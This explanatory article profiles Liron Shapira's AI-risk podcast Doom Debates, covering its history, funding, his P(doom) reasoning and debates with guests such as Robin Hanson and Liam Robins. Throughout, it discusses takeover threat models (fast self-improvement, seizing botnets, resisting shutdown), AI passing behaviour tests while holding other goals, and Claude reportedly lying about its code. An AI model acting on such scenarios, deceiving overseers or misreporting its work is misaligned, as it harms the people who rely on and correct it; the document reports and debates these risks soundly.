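# Doom Debates: Liron Shapira's podcast on AI extinction risk

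## What is Doom Debates, and how did it start?

Doom Debates is a podcast and YouTube show about the risk that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. The software entrepreneur Liron Shapira started it in June 2024 and still hosts it, usually releasing one or two episodes a week. In a typical episode he asks a guest for their "P(doom)" and then argues with them about why it is not higher.

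P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Speakers often leave the time limit vague. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk*, a talk to a group of video makers, Shapira (2026) put his own P(doom) at about 50% over roughly twenty years. He gave the 50% figure again later that year in the interview *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*.

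Shapira and his guests assume listeners know some other terms. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at achieving its goals. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what people want. A "doomer" is someone who thinks doom is likely, and Shapira calls himself one. An accelerationist wants companies to build AI faster and thinks the danger is small or worth accepting.

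Nearly everything on the public record about the show's origins and finances comes from Shapira himself, in talks, interviews and appeals for donations.

### Shapira's route to the show

Shapira was a college student in 2007 when he found the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer and researcher most responsible for the argument that superintelligent AI will, by default, kill everyone. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem long before such AI looked near. He was posting almost daily on how to think clearly, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and later on LessWrong, which became the home of the "rationalists", people who deliberately practice reasoning better. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a 2025 conversation with two other early readers, Shapira likened reading the posts to sitting in the hall while Beethoven composed.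 The lessons in reasoning carried the warning about AI as their "payload". Around 2009, Shapira visited Yudkowsky once a week for perhaps eight weeks, to sit beside him and keep him writing.

None of this made him an activist. He assumed, as he says many LessWrong readers did, that humanity had decades, and he still thought so after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT changed his mind. It seemed to him to reason flexibly and to have solved the "symbol grounding problem", the philosophical puzzle of how words come to have meaning. In a December 2023 interview, which he later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, the host introduced him as the head of a counselling startup by day and one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety by night. The startup, Relationship Hero, sells relationship coaching.

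Shapira wrote alarmed posts on Twitter, some of which went viral, and argued with people who thought the alarm was misplaced. In August 2023 he debated George Hotz, a famous hacker who had founded a self-driving software company, in a live audio session on Twitter. Yudkowsky had debated Hotz a couple of weeks earlier, and Shapira says some of his own fans told him he had done the better job. Their response led him to think that debating had potential. A month after the Hotz debate, he debated a group from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, led by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos. In *Doom Debates*, Shapira summarizes their view as the belief that speeding up a new technology, including superintelligence, always has the highest expected value for humanity.

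Shapira also led chants through a megaphone at protests held by PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI by treaty. The group's protests at OpenAI were among the first topics when the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in May 2024. Shapira reposted the interview as *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me*. Jubilee, a YouTube channel that stages arguments between people with opposed views, invited him on, as did the American talk-show host Dr. Phil. In his 2026 talk, Shapira placed both invitations before the launch of Doom Debates. The Dr. Phil broadcast seems to have come after the launch, since MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, a copy of the show's episode notes, dates his clip of it to 10 September 2024.

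Other people's podcasts finally pushed Shapira to start a show. Prominent guests (he cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) would dismiss the danger with arguments he thought were weak, and the hosts went along with them. Shapira calls this "hate-listening". He had no platform to respond on, and he jokes that he could have named the show *Someone Is Wrong on the Internet*.

The first episode appeared on 10 June 2024, according to the dates in Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*, another copy of the episode notes. The guest, Kelvin Santos, argued that economic competition would keep AIs aligned with humanity until they became superintelligent. After that, he said, a shared system of money and property rights could leave people with a real share of the world's capital. Shapira called this wishful thinking. Two days later he released an episode explaining the podcast's purpose. The other early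 opponents were mostly little-known, including a pseudonymous listener who had volunteered and a man who thought a superintelligence would be too much of a perfectionist to risk attacking humanity. Shapira had expected the show to stay like this, as a video version of his Twitter arguments.

### Formats

Shapira places every episode on a spectrum between debate and interview. He says the two are hard to tell apart because you have to draw out a position before you can argue with it properly. The Santos episode is closer to a debate, while his March 2026 conversation with Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who explained why the next generation of AI will be less friendly than today's, is closer to an interview. With guests he mostly agrees with, Shapira expects about 80% interview and 20% debate.

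When he does debate, he usually asks for the guest's P(doom) early, to a jingle sung by robots, and then goes through the list of claims that leads him to a high number. He calls this list the Doom Train and asks at which stop the guest gets off. He says he uses a technique called "double crux", in which both sides look for the claim that would change their minds if it proved false. He needed little preparation for the political streamer Destiny, whom he walked through the argument. Before debating a guest who has written at length on AI, such as the economist Noah Smith, he may listen to eight hours of material and build an outline of quotations to put to them. The team spends about twelve hours editing a typical episode.

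In a reaction episode, Shapira plays a recording or reads a text by someone who is not there and answers it point by point. He made the first on 21 June 2024, about the psychologist Steven Pinker's appearance on another podcast, and told listeners that he was debating Pinker "in my head". Reactions soon outnumbered debates. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* for 2024 lists 54 posts. Judging by titles and episode notes, about twenty are reactions, including two round-ups of Twitter disputes, and about fifteen are debates in which Shapira took part. The share of reactions peaked in August 2024, at eight of the month's ten episodes.

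That same month, Michaël Trazzi, a fellow podcaster who was considering a donation, pointed out that most of the show's content was "Liron react" and not debate. He was commenting on *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, Doom Debates' page on the fundraising site Manifund. Shapira agreed, and explained that reactions were easy to produce because the original recording supplied the structure. They also let him respond in detail to well-known people without first persuading them to come on, and well-known names bring in viewers through search. He could make better arguments when he didn't have to think of them in real time. Listeners also kept asking for reactions because they too were tired of hearing the subject dismissed on popular podcasts. He planned to keep making about two reactions or solo explainers a week and a debate every two weeks, and to drop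 reactions as more prominent people agreed to appear.

The third of those reasons has an obvious drawback, since the absent speaker cannot think of a better argument either. But a reaction could still lead to a real exchange. In September 2024 Shapira criticised an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, and within three weeks its co-host Keith Duggar came on Doom Debates to argue the points in person. The YouTuber David Shapiro, by contrast, was due to debate Shapira but changed his mind, and became the subject of a second reaction episode. Shapira seems to have kept to the plan over the longer run. The dozen posts from late February to late March 2026 include debates, interviews, listener sessions and appearances on other people's shows, but none has a title that looks like a reaction episode.

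Some episodes replace the usual debate between Shapira and a guest with another format. On 26 August 2024, he moderated a debate on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI's American branch, argued for the bill, and Greg Tanaka, a city councilman in Palo Alto, argued against it. On live call-in shows, Shapira debates members of the audience. The first caller in one episode wanted to discuss whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and in a 2026 session Shapira spent half an hour with a caller who held that superintelligence would not matter for decades. More recently, the team has added "man on the street" episodes, in which they ask members of the public about AI extinction risk.

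Shapira has also borrowed from other shows. On 1 May 2026, he and his producer read Twitter aloud and commented on it during a livestream. In June 2026, at LessOnline, a conference for bloggers and rationalists in Berkeley, he used Jubilee's "Surrounded" format, defending a claim against one attendee after another while the audience voted on when to send in the next.

### The mission and its wording

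The show began without a mission statement. The episode notes from June 2024 describe it as a catalogue of the places where people get off the "doom train". By late August the notes included a request for listeners to help "spread awareness" of the risk of extinction. A two-part mission first appeared in the notes for 25 September: to raise mainstream awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI", and to build "the social infrastructure for high-quality debate".

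The second half reflects a change in Shapira's ambitions. After debating Robin Hanson, an economist he had long admired, and a few academics, he decided that nobody else was arguing the subject better than him. He now wants the show to be a place where people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, feel they have to defend their views. So far Altman has not replied to his invitations. Shapira and his producer now post mock trading cards on Twitter with a person's photograph and the word "Invited", hoping public pressure will make it awkward to refuse. In early 2026 he put the success rate at about one in ten.

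Shapira has since described the mission in calmer terms, calling extinction a "risk" rather than "imminent" and giving the forum more prominence. In a donation appeal from mid-2026, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he describes the mission as lowering P(doom) through "a media institution" for good debate about extinction risk. The Manifund page, which he updated that September, uses the phrase "a popular mainstream-accessible forum".

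Doom Debates is not a neutral forum, and Shapira is open about that. The same page expresses the hope that everyone will come to hold a thoughtful position on extinction risk, ideally one that does not put the chance below 1%. In 2024 he told Trazzi that he was working towards something like the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of staged public debates. In the same reply, he said he would count more support for AI safety laws and PauseAI protests as a measure of success. These aims are compatible only if fair debate tends to move people towards his view, which he plainly believes it does.

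Trazzi had also worried that the name, by pitting doomers against everyone else, might make a technical field look like an apocalyptic cult. Shapira granted that "doom" can sound unserious in policy circles but kept the name because he and his early audience liked it. He said he might change it to something like "AI Safety Roundtable" if the show reached 50,000 listens an episode.

### Staff and money

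For the first year Shapira worked alone and unpaid, living off his startup and savings. He spent about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on contractors who made clips and thumbnails. Then a viewer donated one Bitcoin, which Shapira used to build a studio and hire a full-time producer, Ori Nagel. Nagel, an old acquaintance, had a background in public relations and had worked for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. He runs nearly everything but the hosting, from finding guests to editing, with help from two interns, Alfred Churchill and Ronak Saxena.

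Production costs $150,000 a year, according to figures Shapira updated on Manifund on 3 September 2026. Of that, $120,000 is Nagel's salary, and the rest pays for interns and other outside help. Shapira has drawn no income from the show and has promised to draw none through 2027.

| Source of income, to 3 September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest single donor | $200,000 |
| Next three donors | $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 |
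| 22 donors | $1,000–$5,000 each |
| 52 donors | $10–$500 each |
| YouTube advertising | about $5,000 a year |
| Substack subscriptions | about $5,000 a year |

Shapira says viewers have given "over $250k" in total. The amounts he lists add up to at least $267,000, so the largest donor gave more than half of the total and at most three quarters, depending on how much the others gave within their donation bands. In the mid-2026 appeal, that donor's total was $150,000.

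Shapira deliberately sought large donations. In February 2026, he estimated that advertising would cover the show's costs only if its audience were about 25 times as large, and that ten-dollar subscriptions would fall far short. So he asks for donations of $1,000 or more and calls the donors "Mission Partners". They get access to a private chat channel where they can see early episodes and comment on plans. Institutions had given little by that February. Shapira knows two founders of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, and had approached it, but had not received a grant.

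In August 2026 the show was $50,000 short of what it needed for the rest of the year, and a single donation covered the shortfall. In September it had about $50,000 in the bank, enough to keep the team working until the end of December. Another year at the same pace would cost a further $150,000. Shapira has said that if the money runs out, he will continue alone, with fewer episodes, rougher production and less prominent guests.

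## What does Shapira argue, and how have his forecasts done?

Shapira puts his P(doom) at about 50% but doesn't claim much precision for it. In his February 2026 talk to video makers, he said people could take the whole range from 10% to 90% as his answer, and he called anything below 10% "kinda crazy". Some of his guests doubt that such a number means anything. Shapira told Peter Clarke, host of the podcast Team Futurism, that he says 50% partly to show how far he is from people who say 0.01%. He doesn't object when a guest says 12%.

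His definition of doom covers more than extinction. He told Clarke that doom means permanently losing more than 99% of the value the future could have held. He also offered a simpler definition, a future worth less than the present.

Shapira still puts the chance of doom at 50%, but by a later date. In mid-2025 the date was 2040, in the February talk it was roughly twenty years away, and in the interview with Clarke, recorded in June 2026, it was 2050. He also told Clarke there was a 40% chance of doom by the early 2030s, and a 10% chance of a foom, an AI improving itself to superintelligence in days or weeks, within the next year or two. His estimate for 2040 would therefore be between 40% and 50%, so he has become only slightly more hopeful, if at all. He also expects most of the danger to come in the next several years.

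In the mid-2025 conversation with two other early LessWrong readers, Shapira added that his figure would rise from 50% to about 75% if he knew for certain that someone would build superintelligence. If doom can come only through superintelligence, and both numbers refer to 2040, then he must put the chance of superintelligence by that date at 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or about two in three. His 50% chance of survival would then include about 33 percentage points for nobody building superintelligence and 17 for humanity surviving it. This fits his remark that most of his hope lies in a pause or in superintelligence not arriving.

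### Three claims at LessOnline

At LessOnline on 6 June 2026, Shapira (2026) divided his case into three claims and defended each for about fifteen minutes. He claimed that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first superintelligences, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. The third claim is a fallback in case he is wrong about the second.

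Shapira used "godlike" to mean an intelligence that would astonish us as much as the society of 2046 would astonish a person from the year zero. "Soon" meant within ten years, though he said he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". He offered no timeline of his own and deferred to people who forecast AI for a living, including the AI 2027 team, who published a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

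His first challenger, Igor, pointed out that each generation of AI takes far more electricity to train than the last, and that a godlike one might need more than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so much more efficient designs must be possible. Igor doubted that anyone would find them before 2032, but Shapira was happy to count that date as soon. A later challenger made the stronger objection that companies can build data centers only so fast, and that an AI that programs better than any human, which this challenger expected, might still be poor at physical science. But when asked about twenty years instead of ten, even this challenger was only uncertain. Because Shapira's deadline was as late as 2050, few people in the room would flatly deny his claim.

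The second claim rests on how companies train AI. They reward the outputs they like but can see little of what happens inside the model. Shapira compared the AI to a student who gets an A by spotting the answers reflected in a mirror. The AI may learn to pass every test of good behavior without acquiring the goals its makers intended, and they would find out only when it was too powerful to correct.

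A challenger named Ishan asked why anyone should expect AI to have a hidden urge to harm people. He said an untrained network has no goals, so training should produce roughly the behavior it rewards. When Anthropic's Claude lies about having written good code, he argued, its makers have accidentally taught it to do that, and it has no deeper aim. Shapira replied that someone looking at a lifeless universe five billion years ago would have struggled to believe that self-copying chemistry would one day cover planets. He thinks self-copying, resource-grabbing programs are a similar end point for AI, and that a single runaway line of them would be enough, however pleasant Claude is. Ishan said such a claim needs evidence, and the audience voted him off as Shapira began to reply.

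Ishan was right about the evidence. The analogy makes it plausible that such programs would spread once they existed, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. But his account of Claude's lies is less comforting than he made it sound, because a superintelligence that its makers accidentally trained towards the wrong goal would also be unaligned.

Another challenger, Slava, expected future AI to consist of teams of agents that exchange messages people can read. Shapira agreed that such a team would be easier to inspect. He worried more about a program that started copying itself and had good reason to avoid being readable.

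Shapira enjoys using today's friendly chatbots, but their good behavior doesn't reassure him much. He thinks they behave well largely because they aren't capable enough to do otherwise. They still need people to check and correct them, and the weakness that stops them from running a large project alone also stops them from doing great damage. He thinks the danger begins when AI gets better than the best humans at "steering outcomes", which means achieving real-world results such as a finished building or a national space program. He expects this change to be abrupt, and expects AI to keep making life better until then. He calls this path the "Icarus curve" because Icarus also felt fine on the way up. However, if good behavior in weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave, so is bad behavior, and his case has to rely on theory.

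For the third claim, Shapira used "aligned" to mean that an AI does what its owner wants. He asked the audience to imagine at least five owners, and perhaps 5,000, each with a superintelligence. He compared this to an arms race among fifty nuclear powers, none of which knows how many weapons the others have. If one were about to finish a missile shield, the rest would have a last chance to attack. He did not see how humans would survive that.

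William, the next challenger, thought the race would never start. He argued that the leading labs are perhaps a month or more ahead of the others, and that an aligned, godlike AI would foresee the danger and use that month to stop its rivals. Marius then pointed out that someone arguing for doom has to show that many owners are likely, not just assume it. Shapira admitted he hadn't thought about which outcome was more probable and said he "could go either way". The objection was awkward for him because he expects a foom, and a fast enough foom leaves no time for competitors. About two weeks later, he told Clarke he was "somewhat convinced" that a few early superintelligences might negotiate a peace. Most of his P(doom) now comes from the second claim, that the first superintelligences won't care what humanity wants.

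### Fast and slow routes to doom

Shapira calls a "good old fashioned" foom the most likely way for things to go wrong. He thinks an AI could complete large parts of a takeover in days or hours, though he doesn't insist that the whole takeover would take only days. For example, he says internet security is so poor that an AI could assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in an afternoon.

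Shapira has also come to believe in a slower route to doom, gradual disempowerment, which he calls a "backup way to fail" if there is no foom. He says it is the biggest thing he has changed his mind about since starting Doom Debates, and he gives much of the credit to David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who came on the show. Shapira used to dismiss mass unemployment as a side issue because he thought governments would pay everyone a basic income and people would be richer than before. He now argues that people have power partly because others need their work and ideas. If nobody needs either, only laws and institutions protect people, and institutions tend to decay.

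### The Doom Train

Shapira says the Doom Train is really more of a lattice than a line, but he usually takes guests through its stops in order.

Shapira's argument starts with when superintelligence will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the argument at this step, because earlier AI booms fizzled out and he can imagine another century without superintelligence. The next step is how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Shapira thinks a mind could be far better than Einstein's at getting results, while a skeptic might think that Einstein was close to the limit.

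The next stop on the train is whether intelligence brings morality. Shapira argues that it doesn't have to, citing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Clarke, also a challenger at LessOnline, disagreed. He said that adults don't stamp on ants for fun as children do, and that people leave valuable forests standing to protect spotted owls. Shapira replied that we spare ants only while we have no use for the space they occupy. He added that an AI that set aside habitats for humans would lose ground to AIs that used everything to copy themselves.

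Another stop is whether AIs would seek power. Shapira expects "instrumental convergence", meaning that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. People who get off here think AIs could just be "chill buddies". The last main stop is whether people will solve alignment in time. Shapira associates this stop with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects engineers to solve alignment as they have solved other hard problems.

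The full version has eleven stops. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, debated Shapira at the Manifest conference and published an essay in June 2025 giving a probability for each stop.

| Stop | Chance that the claim is true, according to Robins |
|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
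| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% |
| AI development is safe (people will stop a rogue AGI in time) | 20% |
| Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | Counted with the stop above |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can solve the alignment of superintelligence | 20% |
| Once they solve it, we'll enjoy peace | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |
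| Believing in doom is bad reasoning | No effect either way |

Robins combined these in a flowchart with, in effect, two routes to doom. In one, an unaligned AI takes over, which requires every relevant stop to fail:

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 18.5%

In the other, people build AI far beyond human intelligence and it turns out harmless, moral or obedient, but peace doesn't follow. Robins gave such futures a 20% chance of ending in doom, which added about 12 percentage points and brought the total to 30.63%.

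After the eleven stops, Robins's estimate was well within the range Shapira considers reasonable. He got off because of three considerations he applied afterwards. Past predictions of doom had failed, so he multiplied by 0.75. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, had given an average of 0.12% in a 2023 study, so he multiplied by 0.2. AI developers and senior officials didn't seem alarmed, so he multiplied by 0.6. Together these cut his estimate elevenfold, to 2.76%. He called them "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. Applying them to the odds gives about 3.8%.

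Robins then read Anthropic's research on misbehaving AI agents and lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. By the time he recorded *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* with Shapira, the stops came to 38% and his final figure was just over 3%.

Their estimates differed most on morality, where Shapira gave 2% and Robins gave 30%. Shapira brought up highly intelligent psychopaths, who don't wake up one day and realize they were wrong. Robins said he could be talked down to 20% or even 15%. But Shapira did the most to weaken the three multipliers. He argued that people just before an extinction would still be able to say that humanity had never gone extinct, so we can't use our survival so far to tell whether our world is doomed or safe. He countered the superforecasters with Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that had put the chance of an AI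 catastrophe at 32%. In response to the calm of insiders, he read out praise from former national security officials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Robins changed his multipliers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which turned 38% into about 8%. He doesn't seem to have included his concession on morality in the calculation. Some of the evidence that persuaded him was weak, since publishers choose endorsements to sell books and he hadn't yet read the Samotsvety forecast. He said at the end that his gut feeling was still about 5%.

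Shapira warned during the episode that the stops are not independent, so you can't simply multiply their probabilities. He said a real model would have more like 11,000 stops. He made the point more forcefully against the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who had reached 2.6% through a chain of steps. According to the episode notes, Shapira suspected a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of splitting an outcome into so many uncertain steps that it looks improbable regardless of the facts. That criticism doesn't really fit Robins, whose steps came to 31% before he adjusted them.

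In August 2026 Robins raised his estimate again, to 17.42%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called his earlier adjustments a mistake and dropped two of them. He still included the superforecasters' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050, now 0.88%, giving it a weight of 60% and his own estimate of 42.22% a weight of 40%. He cited a year of rapid progress, including AI breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science, and warnings from the insiders whose silence had once reassured him.

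He had grown more hopeful about one stop. A series of alarming but limited AI incidents had got the attention of companies and governments, so he now gave people a 30% chance of stopping a rogue AI in time. He took the incidents as a sign that the danger would grow gradually, which counts against the sudden break that Shapira expects.

### The unemployment forecast and what would change his mind

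Shapira's clearest dated forecast failed. In 2023, friends told him they had laid people off because chatbots could do most of their work, and he concluded that such layoffs would spread. He predicted that the US unemployment rate, then about 4%, would rise by at least two percentage points by mid-2025, but it hardly moved.

He brought up the mistake himself in the mid-2025 conversation and extended the deadline by two years, to mid-2027, though he allowed that it might take as many as five. The wrong forecast about jobs shows that Shapira expected a new ability to transform the world faster than it did, but it doesn't refute a forecast about extinction.

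Shapira has said he would worry less if AIs became better than the best humans at steering large projects and no disaster began, because his hypothesis would start "breaking". Ten years with little progress would make him push back his timeline, but he would still expect doom once superhuman AI arrived. This is a real test, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do now, because the decisive evidence would come only after someone had built the kind of AI he fears.

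In the meantime, he wants an international treaty to pause AI. He supports Yudkowsky's version, in which countries adopt the treaty through ordinary democratic politics and then enforce it. If a rogue developer refused to shut down a data center, enforcement could escalate as far as an airstrike. Shapira resents hearing this summarized as a call to bomb data centers, because that summary leaves out the treaty and every step before the strike.

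A pause appeals to him because, by his own numbers, a treaty that halved the two-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2040 would cut his P(doom) from 50% to 25% if nothing else changed. But he doesn't seem to expect people to act in time. When a challenger named Federico suggested at LessOnline that warnings like Shapira's would lead researchers to slow down and make AI safer, Shapira replied that "humanity is generally insane".

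## What happened in the main debates?

Shapira first restates the guest's view until the guest accepts the summary. He compares this to Kirby, the Nintendo character who sucks up his opponents. His standard is the "ideological Turing test", which you pass by arguing a view so well that people who hold it take you for one of them. He then looks for the crux of the disagreement, and he tends to raise his own objections late, once he knows what he is arguing against. He says he doesn't try to win the debate or convert the guest.

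The economist Robin Hanson was the guest whose position was hardest for Shapira to learn to argue. For Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024), released on 5 July, Shapira went through Hanson's past debates, blog posts and tweets, and practiced arguing his side. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira (2024) said this preparation wasn't quite enough. He said that most guests hold a few loosely connected beliefs about AI and he can soon argue their position as well as they can, but that Hanson was a "pufferfish" who had another study or theory behind every answer. Shapira asked so many questions that viewers complained the debate felt like an interview, and Hanson said at the end that he could have heard more of Shapira's own position.

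Shapira then spent five hours going over the recording and published the replies he wished he had given. He estimated that his arguments in the debate were about 60% as good as they would have been with unlimited time to think. Hanson had no chance to respond to the new replies, and the fullest account of the debate is Shapira's.

### Hanson and the warning signs

Hanson and Shapira debated whether extinction from AGI is plausible any time soon. Shapira wanted to continue the argument about foom that Hanson and Yudkowsky had on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson's P(doom) was below 1%. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira called this "shockingly different" from his own.

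Hanson measures AI progress by how many jobs AI replaces. On that trend, AGI could take a century. Shapira looks at how many kinds of task AI can do, and how well. He thought it mattered more that self-driving taxis could handle San Francisco than that they had put few drivers out of work by 2024.

They also disagreed about why humans came to dominate the planet. Hanson credits culture. Humans copy one another better than apes do, so their innovations spread and accumulate. If growth comes from a whole society, a single AI can't easily race ahead of everyone else. Shapira answered that culture is just brains "passing notes", and that an ape who copied physicists perfectly still wouldn't discover relativity. He also noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess from the rules alone, without centuries of human chess books. And if the slow part of progress is spreading ideas,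 he argued, a giant AI would remove the delay because it would only have to pass ideas between its own parts.

Hanson thinks that if AI becomes dangerous, people will see it taking jobs faster and have time to respond. Shapira compared this to tigers waiting until the Industrial Revolution to start evolving defenses against humans. The comparison is a little unfair, since governments can pass laws much faster than tigers can evolve. It works only if AI improves too fast for governments to respond, which Hanson doubts.

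Hanson reached his low figure by listing seven assumptions behind the doom scenario and multiplying their probabilities. If each is 50% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all seven hold is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Shapira objected, as he later did to Robins, that the assumptions aren't independent. If an AI has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals unlike ours, it has probably also got past the people monitoring it.

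Neither Shapira nor Hanson changed his mind, but Shapira thought they had found two cruxes: whether one mind can become vastly superhuman, and whether economic data would give a warning in time. When a reader asked what might lower his own P(doom), Shapira said the most likely thing was learning that AI is still fifty years or more from human intelligence, as Hanson believes. So resolving the first crux could change either man's mind. The second is harder to settle, because AI kept getting more capable over the next year while unemployment hardly moved. That fits both Shapira's view that job losses come too late to be a warning and Hanson's view that impressive abilities don't transform the economy by themselves.

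### Does P(doom) mean anything?

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, reject the question Shapira asks every guest. They debated him for nearly three hours in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (November 2024). Masrani and Chugg follow the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Shapira defended the Bayesian view he learned from Yudkowsky.

For a Bayesian, a probability measures how confident someone should be, given what they know. New evidence E changes the probability of a hypothesis H by a fixed rule:

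P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The rule needs a starting probability, and people disagree about where to get one. One idealized answer is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out, but many Bayesians treat it as the standard that good reasoning approximates.

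Popperians think knowledge grows through bold guesses and attempts to refute them. Someone had to invent the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun before anyone could test it, and Bayes' rule doesn't invent theories. They also deny that scientists are looking for probable theories. The more specific a theory is, the more ways it can be wrong, so "it will rain tomorrow at noon" is less probable than "it will rain tomorrow". Someone who wanted only high probability would therefore do best to claim almost nothing. Deutsch looks instead for explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning you can't change their details without spoiling them.

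A Popperian can still accept a probability for a coin toss, because there is a good theory of coins and a long record of tosses. Nobody has either for human extinction by AI. On this view, "50%" only expresses a feeling, and it protects the speaker from criticism because neither survival nor extinction would prove it wrong.

Masrani has also published what the episode notes call a disproof of probabilistic induction. The best-known argument of this kind is one that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in 1983. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and it lands heads. The chance that it is double-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Popper and Miller would split the hypothesis into two statements that are together equivalent to it:

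- The coin is double-headed or this toss lands heads. Its probability rises from 3/4 to 1, by simple logic.
- The coin is double-headed or this toss lands tails. Its probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

They took the second statement to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Because its probability falls, they concluded that evidence never supports what a theory says about anything not yet observed.

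Bayesians have a reply that seems good. They say the second statement is an odd thing to call a "part" of the hypothesis, and that its probability falls because the toss has just ruled out tails. Meanwhile, the chance that the *next* toss lands heads has risen from 3/4 to 5/6, which is a prediction about something nobody has observed.

The Bayesian case for putting numbers on one-off events is more practical. An election happens only once, but you can collect all the events a forecaster called 70% likely and check whether about 70% of them happened. You can test prediction markets, where people bet on such events, the same way. People also have to act before they know the answer. Someone who refuses to estimate the chance of a disaster still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and in doing so treats the risk as large or small.

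Masrani's best objection to this was data suggesting that forecasts more than a year ahead are poorly calibrated, since most P(doom) estimates extend decades ahead. So the Bayesians have the better argument about whether P(doom) has a meaning, but that doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had made this narrower complaint in a July 2024 blog post, which argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira dismissed the post as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning. His dismissal was too quick, because someone can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still start from a bad guess.

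Shapira has a more modest defense of asking for the number. He grants that people who accept his broad range would waste their time arguing over 30% versus 70%. But more than a third of his guests reject the question or give a far lower figure, so asking quickly shows where they disagree.

The three men put off discussing superintelligence itself until a second debate. In *Is P(doom) meaningful?*, Chugg and Masrani jokingly asked their listeners for their "credence" that it would be as much fun as the first.

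### Tegmark against Ball

In November 2025, Shapira moderated a debate on whether to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban, which his institute had called for in October. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against it.

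Ball first objected that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to write the law. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems and write better code than any human, but pose no threat of taking over. A ban might well cover that system. He also thought researchers would have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, so a ban would give one government-approved group a monopoly.

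Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. He complained that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence, and he wanted an "FDA for AI". Drug companies have to show regulators that a new medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, and AI companies would have to do the same for their systems. Companies building the most powerful systems would have to show that they could keep control of them.

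Ball thought such a regulator would soon take on other concerns. He wouldn't much mind if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to vote "no". But he thought a panel that included unions and other interested groups might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. He preferred to let companies release products, let courts make them pay for harm, and base standards on that experience later. When Tegmark asked who would collect the damages if everyone was dead, Ball agreed that lawsuits don't work for extreme risks. For engineered viruses, he favored controls at later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

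In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira asked both guests for their P(doom) after more than an hour. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. (Shapira repeated this as 0.1%, and again in his recap.) Tegmark said over 90%, but that was the chance of losing control if companies could legally launch superintelligence without approval. He based it on a study he wrote with MIT students, which found that a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. He was fairly hopeful about what would actually happen, partly because he thought China's leaders would never allow a technology that might overthrow them.

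Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark said the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, wouldn't have released it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects.

In his closing statement, Ball said that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. This was fair, since Tegmark had mostly defended a licensing system. Tegmark had explained that the institute deliberately kept its call for a ban vague, to build political support before experts worked out the details.

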